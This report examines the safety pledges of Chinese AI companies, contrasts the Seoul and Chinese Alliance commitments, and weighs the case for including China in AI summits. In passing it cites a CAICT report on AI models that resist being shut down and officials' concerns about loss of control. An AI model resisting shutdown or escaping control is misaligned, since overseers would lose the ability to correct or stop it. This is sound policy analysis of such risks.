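# Chinese AI companies' safety commitments and the case for including China in AI safety summits

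## The summits, the two sets of commitments and who signed them

Since 2023, governments have held a series of international summits on advanced AI, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether China should be included. Both sides cite safety promises by Chinese companies. The Beijing developer Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December, seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the Alliance commitments), which a Chinese industry alliance had issued.

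In this dispute, "China" can mean the Chinese government, AI companies or AI safety researchers, and their records at the summits differ a good deal. The government can send a minister to a summit where no Chinese company makes a commitment, or decline to sign a statement in the same week that a Chinese company signs a pledge.

### Four summits

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where officials, technology executives, researchers and civil society groups discussed "frontier" AI, the most capable models of the day. The participants wanted a follow-up every six months, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, but the gaps between summits grew. The subject also widened from safety to innovation, investment and development. Switzerland is due to host the next summit.

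| Summit | Was China's government invited? | Did it attend? | Did it sign the main statement? | Pledges by Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes, to the ministerial meeting | Yes, a vice minister | Yes | None reported |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes, to the ministerial meeting | Yes | No | Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | Yes | Yes, a vice premier | Yes | MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments three days before the opening |
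| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes, a vice minister | Yes | None reported |

Representatives of Chinese government, research and industry all attended the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Nations and AI experts convene for day one* named China among the countries that had confirmed attendance, and *AI Safety in China #19*, by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, records that Beijing sent a vice minister. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which calls for cooperation on the risks of advanced AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences in its attendance list, and Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists Tencent among the companies.

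China attended the ministerial meeting of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 but did not sign its statement. The leaders met online on 21 May and the ministers met in person the next day. CSIS reports that the organisers kept Bletchley's invitation list but invited China only to the ministerial meeting. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), lists nineteen governments, including China, as the main participants in that meeting. It also names the 27 countries that adopted the ministers' statement together with the European Union. China is the only one of the nineteen missing from that list. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens with the same list of countries. Neither document explains why China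 is missing, so they do not show that it refused to sign.

The Chinese government's participation in the summits peaked in Paris. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a member of the Politburo, attended as President Xi Jinping's special representative, which Concordia AI calls a significant step up from the vice minister at Bletchley. China joined around 60 countries in signing the final statement, according to China Daily's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign. Chinese researchers were also more visible. At a side event, a group of universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries.

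China took part in the New Delhi summit, but on a small scale. India formally invited Beijing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit*. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described China as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year; this is fair as a description of scale but not literally accurate. Vice Minister of Science and Technology Chen Jiachang spoke at the plenary session on 19 February, according to I-AIIG (2026), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University. The institute's vice dean, Liang Zheng, had served as the Chinese expert in one of the summit's working groups and submitted recommendations on the final documents. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American policy institute IAPS, describes a smaller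 Chinese delegation than at Paris, fewer announcements, and speeches that mostly repeated old positions.

Perrigo was also writing before the declaration came out. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that both China and the United States had endorsed it when the organisers released it late on the Saturday. China is named in the list that follows the official text (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

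Companies also made pledges at the New Delhi summit, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as signatories, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. None of these is Chinese, though the article may not name every signatory. A Chinese company's signature would have been little evidence about safety, because the pledges were to publish anonymised data on how people use the companies' systems and to test those systems better in underrepresented languages. IAPS calls these commitments "fairly mild from a frontier AI perspective".

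The United States and China both signed the summit statements at Bletchley and New Delhi. Of the two, only the United States signed at Seoul and only China signed at Paris. Because the New Delhi Declaration leaves out frontier AI, the Bletchley Declaration remains the only summit statement on severe risks from advanced AI that both countries have signed.

### How one Chinese company signed at Seoul

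The companies made their pledges separately from the governments. On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers met, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Seoul commitments. The central promise was to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how a company will assess severe risks from its models and the threshold at which it will decline to develop or deploy one. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists nine American companies (including Amazon and xAI), two from South Korea, two from the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, France and China.

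The Chinese signatory was Zhipu, which develops the GLM models and trades outside China as Z.ai. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, contributed a statement on the need to align AI with human values to the British press release. He also mentioned the signing to a Chinese audience the following month, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year.

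Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, though the British and Korean organisers had hoped for more. The Carnegie Endowment article *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the people behind the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, because they saw that a pledge without the second AI power would be worth much less. It adds that the low Chinese turnout was "not necessarily due to lack of interest", but does not say which companies the organisers approached or what they answered. Tencent did not sign, even though it took part in the ministers' session in Seoul and so was plainly willing to be seen there.

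One possible explanation is that large Chinese companies were waiting for a Chinese set of commitments, which came seven months after Seoul. According to Singer, Beijing likes to launch a domestic version of an AI policy idea before or alongside accepting the international one. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. That habit would have given companies good reason to wait. But Singer quotes no company as saying it waited for this reason, and a company that simply disliked the Seoul terms would have behaved in the same way.

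In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, on its Entity List. This was eight months after the Seoul summit and a few weeks before the next one. American firms need a licence to supply listed organisations with controlled technology. The department said that Zhipu's AI research helps to modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. The listing was an export-control decision unrelated to the Seoul commitments.

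On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added new organisations to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, the American chipmaker Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic. These additions brought the number of signatories to twenty, three of them Chinese. MiniMax builds language models and character chatbots, and 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source models.

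Singer had argued ten days earlier that new Chinese signatures at Paris could lay the ground for a worldwide industry consensus. Only two start-ups signed, which fell well short of that. DeepSeek, whose new model had just shaken the markets, did not sign, and neither did Alibaba or Tencent. According to MLex, Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Zhipu and MiniMax, which had accepted the Seoul terms.

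### The Alliance commitments and their seventeen signatories

By then the large companies had signed a different text, the Alliance commitments, which seventeen companies endorsed on 24 December 2024. Its six points cover safety teams, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or cause harm), data and infrastructure security, transparency and research.

The body behind the text is the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry consortium that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, serves as the Alliance's secretariat and runs it from day to day. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the Alliance's secretary-general. So although the text describes itself as industry self-regulation, the ministry has close ties to the Alliance.

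That closeness gives the promises weight in China. Singer cites as a precedent the recommendations and industry pledge that AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up in 2019 and 2020, which later contributed to binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might therefore treat an Alliance pledge as a preview of regulation. But it might equally sign because a ministry's institute has asked it to, in which case the signature is weaker evidence of what the company itself believes. The British and Korean governments, which organised the Seoul summit, had no comparable influence over most of the companies they asked to sign.

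The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) gives the signatories under their legal names, some in literal translation, and it is easy to miss who they are. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Beijing Zero One Everything" is 01.AI and "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax. Under their familiar names the seventeen are:

- **Large technology groups:** Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, and ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine
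- **Developers of large language models:** DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- **Older AI and security companies:** SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, 4Paradigm and 360
- **State telecom operators:** China Mobile, and China Telecom through its AI subsidiary

All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments are on this list. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments first, while MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Alliance text first and the Seoul commitments about six weeks later. Counting each company once, 34 had signed at least one of the two texts by the time the Paris summit opened. Fourteen of the seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed only the Alliance text. DeepSeek never signed the text that OpenAI signed, so the claim that "DeepSeek has made the same commitments as OpenAI" is true only if the two texts are equivalent.

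Two notable absences from the first seventeen signatories are Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, and StepFun, a model developer in Shanghai. Singer counted Moonshot's reasoning model of the time, along with DeepSeek's, as a competitor to OpenAI's o1.

The heads of three start-ups missing from the Alliance's first list of signatories had still spoken about AI safety. According to Concordia AI, they did so at the June 2024 conference where Zhang Peng mentioned the Seoul commitments. Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility of a model with intentions of its own, and the head of Baichuan compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. The head of ModelBest talked about the dangers of putting models into robots.

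The Alliance called the seventeen the "first companies to sign", which suggests that it expected more, but it is unclear whether any others have signed. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT led the release of a successor text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which builds on the December pledges and adds a seventh, on international cooperation. CnAISDA's members issued the framework as a group, and it does not list any companies. CAICT said that it would work with the companies that had signed to put the framework into practice, but did not say which companies it meant or how many there now were. The framework is therefore not evidence that any particular company outside the original seventeen has signed.

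## How the commitments are used for and against including China

### The 2023 quarrel over Bletchley

British politicians were arguing about China's place at the summits before any company had signed any commitments. In September 2023 the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that the government had invited China to the Bletchley summit. He said Britain could not keep its public safe from the risks of AI if it were to "exclude one of the leading nations" in the field. HuffPost UK predicted a furious backlash from Conservative MPs. A week earlier, news had broken that a parliamentary researcher had been arrested on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wanted to keep China out because it was not part of the "free world", and said that engaging with it "only makes us look weak".

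Prime Minister Rishi Sunak defended the invitation in a speech the week before the summit. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023), a report by the trade site Telecoms.com. His predecessor, Liz Truss, had written to urge him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing treats AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security", and cited Britain's 2020 decision to strip Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks as the right precedent. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) adds that she wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. She also said that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such a summit.

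Truss was writing about the Chinese state, so a company's signature is relevant to only a small part of her objection, which is whether Chinese developers will keep promises about their models. That part matters because developers run most of the tests and decide when to release a model. But even if Zhipu kept every promise, that would not answer her points about state control or working with allies. Nor would a broken promise by Zhipu prove that Beijing breaks its own agreements.

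Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, quoted Truss's prediction and granted that it "may well be true", but still backed the invitation, arguing that nobody can solve a global problem of this kind without China's buy-in. This position is slightly odd, because it is hard to see what China's buy-in is worth if China will not keep its agreements.

Garfinkel and Heim's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* reports on a workshop that GovAI, a research organisation, held before the Bletchley summit. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China's government into useful talks, since bodies such as the G7 and the OECD exclude it by default. They expected China to adopt a framework more readily if it could see itself as a co-creator. They also thought Chinese policy still had a "plasticity" that it would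 lose as Beijing wrote its own rules. On this view, China should be invited in order to influence its domestic policy, which doesn't require trusting it to keep the commitments it signs.

There is some evidence that this happened. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) draw on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They conclude that the presence of senior Chinese AI figures at international forums, including Bletchley, helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though one that ranks below economic growth. Nobody can know what would have happened without the invitation, but Truss's objection does not address this benefit.

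### Singer's argument from the pledges

The Alliance commitments gave supporters of including China new evidence for their case. Singer made the argument most fully in a January 2025 article for Carnegie.

Singer argues that Chinese industry is converging on the Seoul model. The Seoul and Chinese commitments both include red-teaming for severe threats, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal structures responsible for security. Because some of the language is identical, he sees good reason to believe that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He concedes that the Seoul text is built around thresholds and the Chinese text is not, so the convergence is partial.

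Singer's argument also relies on the ministry's backing and on the Alliance pledges of 2019 and 2020, which preceded regulation. That regulation dealt with online content, which Beijing had its own strong reasons to control. A pledge can foreshadow regulation only where the state wants to regulate, and Singer himself suspects that the government might see thresholds for dangerous models as too restrictive while it is trying to show that it embraces AI.

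More recent events somewhat support Singer's case. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. A policy document Beijing released in September 2026 also adds loss of control to its list of risks. Neither shows that the Alliance commitments had any effect, but both are what one would expect if Singer were right about the direction.

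Singer also argues that pledges binding companies in only one of the two leading AI powers are of limited use, because a dangerous model can do harm abroad wherever its developer is based. Under such pledges, a company that holds a model back loses ground to rivals that have promised nothing. He thinks companies can agree where governments cannot. When he wrote, the US and Chinese governments had agreed on little about advanced AI beyond a statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In his view, companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent.

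All of this supports including Chinese companies, but it is a much weaker argument for including the Chinese government. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) called the government's invitation to Bletchley "politically challenging but ultimately correct" on the grounds of shared interest. No government wants terrorists to be able to build a bioweapon easily, or a powerful AI system to deceive its own developers. His argument does not rely on company pledges, and he published it two months before the Alliance commitments existed.

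### From a signature to a seat

Anyone who cites the pledges as a reason to invite China's government makes three separate inferences. They infer the company's intentions from its pledge, the state's intentions from the company's, and from either of these that China should have a place at the summit. Most of the named opponents spoke in 2023, before there were any pledges, so some of the objections below are ones that critics could raise, not ones that a particular critic has raised.

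A sceptic could object that signing the commitments is weak evidence of a company's intentions, because they are voluntary, nobody fines a company for ignoring them, and signing brings good publicity. Sunak came close to this view when he said, of AI developers everywhere, that they cannot "mark their own homework". The objection doesn't count against China in particular, because it applies equally to Zhipu and OpenAI, which signed the same text. The usual reply is that outsiders can check whether a company keeps a public promise, but this reply is weak for a promise to be careful, which is much harder to check than a promise to publish a document.

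One could also object that Chinese companies are too close to the state for their pledges to be independent. Truss comes closest to making this objection with her Huawei comparison, since Britain shut Huawei out of 5G because of its close association with the Chinese government, as Chatham House explains. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, and said this probably happened with "Chinese government awareness", according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation "groundless". The accusation does not concern red-teaming or safety teams, but an official who believes it will not put much trust in a safety pledge from DeepSeek.

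Singer, by contrast, argues that the same closeness makes the pledges count for more, because the state backs them. Both sides have a point, but both can overstate it. Supporters who stress the ministry's backing cannot also present the pledges as the industry's free opinion, and opponents who regard the companies as arms of the state can hardly dismiss their promises as irrelevant to what the state will do.

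A critic could correctly object that a company's commitments do not bind its government. No promise by Alibaba commits China's armed forces or security services. Singer does not claim otherwise, and he says voluntary commitments do not replace regulation. He replies that companies build the most capable models, so an agreement among them would cover a good part of the risk even if governments never joined. That is true of accidents and criminal misuse, but not of a government's own use of AI, which was what worried Truss.

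Attendance may give China standing or access it would otherwise lack. Duncan Smith's remark about looking weak is a version of the worry about standing. Garfinkel and Heim listed more practical drawbacks: other participants might be less keen to come, the meeting might become more quarrelsome, and people might avoid some subjects with Chinese representatives in the room. On access, Singer concedes that technical exchanges about safety could improve China's AI capabilities, and he wants Britain to vet them for that risk.

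In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argue AI safety talks also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were referring to meetings between the two governments, and a plenary speech at a summit presumably reveals much less.

The pledges have little bearing on any of these drawbacks, and the main argument for inviting China does not depend on them either. Before any Chinese company had signed a pledge, Sunak and Cleverly said they wanted China's government at Bletchley because China was a leading AI power. By their reasoning, a country whose developers refused to make any safety promises would be at least as important to invite. The pledges are more useful for deciding which companies to invite and what to ask of them.

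### Options between a full seat and exclusion

Summit organisers have never treated China's inclusion as all or nothing, though much of the dispute does. By Horsfall's account, Chinese officials attended both days at Bletchley but were not invited to a public meeting on the safety and security risks of AI. At Seoul, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' session. Garfinkel and Heim suggested side meetings among smaller groups as a partial remedy for the loss of candour. Limiting which sessions China attends reduces what it can learn, but can also exclude it from discussion of the risks that justified inviting it.

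Singer would instead choose subjects that he considers unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities or to expose Western ones. He takes three from a statement by Western and Chinese scientists: agreements on emergency preparedness, a framework to stop work on models above certain levels of risk, and funding for research on how to verify developers' safety tests.

#### Researchers or companies only

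A summit could also admit Chinese researchers without officials. The obvious partner is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted at the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues find that its main function is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, although some of its members run such tests. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Singer and colleagues believe that some of these experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government's support probably comes mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions.

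Meeting the association therefore does not avoid the Chinese state. Its leaders credibly claim government support, though the exact relationship is unclear, and one of its members is CAICT, the ministry institute that runs the AI Industry Alliance. This may help a host who wants an informed conversation, because the association's experts can carry ideas back to officials, but a host who wants to keep Beijing at a distance would gain little.

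The Seoul commitments already offer the companies-only option. Thorbecke, who found the recent talks between presidents disappointing, puts more hope in companies and researchers from both countries sharing information about risks without a treaty. At least one Chinese signatory has spoken in favour of something like this. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, recently said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, will require international cooperation.

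#### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing but did not formalise it. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue now existed. He also said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

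Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that an alert system does not require the two sides to trust each other first, only to accept that they share vulnerabilities. That is a fair answer to Truss, whose objection assumes that an agreement is worthless without trust. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers it. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They also note that the private sector has no part in the arrangement.

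The November meeting produced little more. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No company pledge could have settled that question. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American labs had to keep their lead, so he evidently thinks the US can negotiate with China while distrusting it. Thorbecke notes that China's official account gave the AI talks a single line, and she calls the military point "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

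So far the Chinese and US governments have talked mostly about incidents and military use. The Seoul and Alliance commitments cover what developers should do before a release. In the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China-US AI dialogue, what to discuss next", 2026), Gilad Abiri proposes adding that subject to the talks. If the governments did so, the company pledges would be a natural starting text.

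#### The Paris Call and the G20

Willing countries could also go ahead without China. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. In it, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models under their control.

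The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes China or a Chinese company. The United States, Google and Meta also did not sign.

The three Chinese companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments are thus not among the signatories of a text that builds on them. The declaration does not say whether anyone asked them to sign. Their absence matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The Paris Call acknowledges the risk that users will remove these models' safeguards, and Chinese developers are especially competitive in open-weight models. Agreement may have been easier without China, but Macron's group has no promise from some of the developers whose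 models the passage covers. The commitments also bind signatories so loosely that CeSIA, a French safety group, says the text lacks teeth.

Britain's plan for 2027 avoids the dispute over whether to invite China because it relies on Britain's presidency of the G20, of which China is already a member. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Andy Burnham will put AI at the top of the agenda and seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would rest on four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that these were the start of a conversation and that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom, according to a transcript published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Britain takes over the presidency at the Miami summit in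 mid-December, where Trump and Xi are also due to meet.

China already belongs to the G20, so nobody has to decide whether it deserves a seat. But the group works by consensus, which means China, like the United States, can hold out for weaker wording. Companies are not members, and Britain would still need a way to bring in the developers whose conduct the compact is meant to govern, including Chinese ones. If the compact did secure independent checks, though, it would largely answer the complaint that companies can sign without changing what they do.

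## What the two texts promise

The Alliance and Seoul commitments both cover everyday safety practices, such as red-teaming and telling users about a model's limits, but only the Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds and to hold back a model that crosses them. Supporters of inclusion often describe the Alliance commitments as a Chinese counterpart to the Seoul commitments. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) write in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the Alliance commitments "closely mirror" the Seoul text, which is fair for the everyday practices but not for the thresholds.

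### The Seoul commitments

The text published by the UK government applies only to frontier models. Signatories promise to manage the risks of these models effectively, to be accountable for doing so, and to be suitably open with outsiders, including governments.

Most of the detail concerns risk management, which follows a sequence:

1. Assess the model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
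2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduces them, and monitor how close the model is to crossing one.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks within those thresholds.
4. Continue developing or deploying the model only if the remaining risk stays below the thresholds. If no safeguards can achieve that, do not develop or deploy it at all.

The main weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds. It must explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations, but the text has no list of risks and no minimum standard. A lax company could choose thresholds it would never reach. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

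Accountability means assigning roles and resources to this work. Under the transparency outcome, companies must publish how they are keeping the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home government. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing their models.

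Every signatory had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, which was the only firm deadline. The original text makes no separate provision for later signatories such as MiniMax and 01.AI.

### The Alliance commitments

The Alliance text covers AI models in general, so its scope is wider. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the six promises in English:

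1. **Safety teams and risk management.** Name a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialist team and manage risks throughout development and deployment.
2. **Model testing.** Red-team models before every release or update.
3. **Data security.** Look for poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and control who can see it.
4. **Infrastructure security.** Run regular penetration tests, which simulate attacks on the company's own systems, and prepare a response to incidents.
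5. **Transparency.** Disclose safety measures, explain what a model can and cannot do, and inform the public of potential risks.
6. **Frontier safety research.** Study the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

Some of the Alliance's wording is very close to the Seoul text. Seoul signatories promise to report a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and Alliance signatories promise information about its "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups also promise to use AI to help solve the great problems of the world or society. In the Seoul text, these promises appear in a list of current best practices before the numbered commitments. The Alliance text has much in common with that list and far less with the sequence of commitments built on thresholds.

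| Subject | Seoul commitments | Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | By dedicated experts before every release or update; no severe threats named |
| Thresholds | Required for severe risks, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", undefined |
| Duty to stop | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below a threshold | None |
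| Published framework with a deadline | Yes, by the Paris summit | None; a general promise to disclose safety measures |
| Government and outside involvement | Input on thresholds and sharing of sensitive details, both "as appropriate"; companies explain any role for outsiders | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure |
| Data and infrastructure security | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards, mainly for unreleased model weights | Detailed duties on data poisoning, encryption, access, penetration tests and incident response |
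| Open-source releases | No separate clause | "Appropriate safety measures", undefined |

The Alliance text commits companies to more on data and infrastructure. Its red-teaming clause is also stricter about timing, because it covers updates as well as new releases. Its line on open-source projects covers an area that matters a great deal to Chinese developers, though the word "appropriate" leaves the choice of measures to the company. The Seoul text has no such line, but its rule on thresholds applies to any deployment, which plainly includes publishing a model's weights.

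The Alliance text is weaker wherever a company might have to give something up. Unlike the Seoul text, it sets no deadline and doesn't commit companies to hold back a model or to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

### What the red-teaming is for

Singer overstates the resemblance by describing both sets of companies as promising to red-team for severe threats. The Alliance clause commits companies to concentrating on a model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on its performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could do all of this without checking whether its model helps people build weapons.

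Alex Colville raises a more basic objection in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He argues that "safety" in the Alliance text probably refers first to political security. In March 2025 China's internet regulator released standards that require developers to red-team their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the seventeen original Alliance signatories had contributed to the standards.

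A later report by CAICT, which drafted the commitments, gives Colville's reading some support. The *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026) cites the Alliance's own safety benchmark as an example of content safety testing. The report's examples of testing for dangerous capabilities against thresholds are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the American evaluator METR. But a 2025 update to the benchmark added a category for frontier risks, the report discusses models that resist being shut down, and the Alliance text itself mentions "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. So Colville is right that a promise to red-team may mean political testing, but he doesn't show that it means only that.

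### Can a "baseline" be a threshold?

The Alliance signatories come closest to promising thresholds when they undertake to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese wording, in a CAICT announcement reposted by Secrss, is 主动设定符合实际需求的安全风险基线, or more literally "proactively set safety risk baselines that fit actual needs". "Realistic" is therefore a loose translation, and the Chinese leaves open whose needs count. The announcement carries the July 2025 version of the text, but this commitment did not change between versions.

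CAICT uses the word for baseline, 基线 (*jixian*), in more than one sense, so the word alone doesn't settle the matter. Its 2026 report applies the word to OpenAI's safety framework, under which OpenAI deploys only models with a risk rating of medium or lower, which is effectively a threshold. Two pages later, the same report advises developers to set a "safety baseline" at the design stage, meaning a common security architecture and entry standards. These are closer to design requirements than to a point at which work must stop.

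CAICT's *AI Risk Governance Report* (2024), published in the same month as the Alliance commitments, explains that the Seoul signatories promised to set "risk thresholds" (风险阈值, *fengxian yuzhi*) and to pause development and deployment when the risk is too great. CAICT therefore understood the stronger promise and had a more exact word available. Its choice of a vaguer word for the Chinese companies looks deliberate, though CAICT has not explained it.

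The phrase allows a company to treat its baseline as a threshold and refuse to release any model that crosses it, but does not require this. A company could also keep the promise by writing a list of minimum security requirements.

### A model that helps to build a biological weapon

Suppose a company tests a new model before release and finds that it gives serious help with making a biological weapon. The company adds safeguards, but testers can still get dangerous answers.

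Under the Seoul commitments, the company should already have a threshold that covers this case. The text doesn't name biological weapons, but they are an obvious example of a severe risk. Ministers named them in their own plans for shared thresholds a day after the companies signed, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. The company must compare the risk that remains after its safeguards with its threshold. It may release the model if that risk is below the threshold, but otherwise it must not deploy the model or develop it further. If the company set the threshold too high or left out biological weapons, the duty to stop might never apply, although the company would have failed to set thresholds properly.

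A company that had signed only the Alliance commitments would have fewer obligations. Its safety team must assess the risk and follow the company's own process for reducing it. If the company releases the model, it must inform the public of potential risks, which it can do in the model's documentation or the service agreement. If it publishes the weights, it must take "appropriate" safety measures. The text doesn't forbid the release, so the company could release the model with a warning and still comply, unless it had chosen to treat its baseline as a point at which it must stop.

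CAICT's advice to companies is stricter than the promises it drafted for them. In its 2024 report, CAICT recommends that companies postpone or cancel deployment when a high-priority risk would have a large impact and is hard to reduce quickly. It also recommends that they compare the remaining risk with the level they consider acceptable before deploying. This is similar to the last step of the Seoul sequence, but no company has signed this guidance.

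In this example, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI would have a duty to stop because they signed both texts, but these commitments would not require DeepSeek or Alibaba to do so.

### The July 2025 version

The July 2025 successor text did not close this gap. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth now also promises to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse in "high-risk scenarios". A new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, also promises public education and training to reduce unequal access to AI.

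The revision made the commitments somewhat stronger on misuse and weaker on loss of control. The new sixth commitment would cover the biological weapon better than the old one. At the meeting where the text was released, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse AI to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But the text does not mention these risks, and companies that promise to "prevent" abuse have not promised to withhold a model. The revision also removed the references to agents and robots, along with the only mention of "uncontrollable elements".

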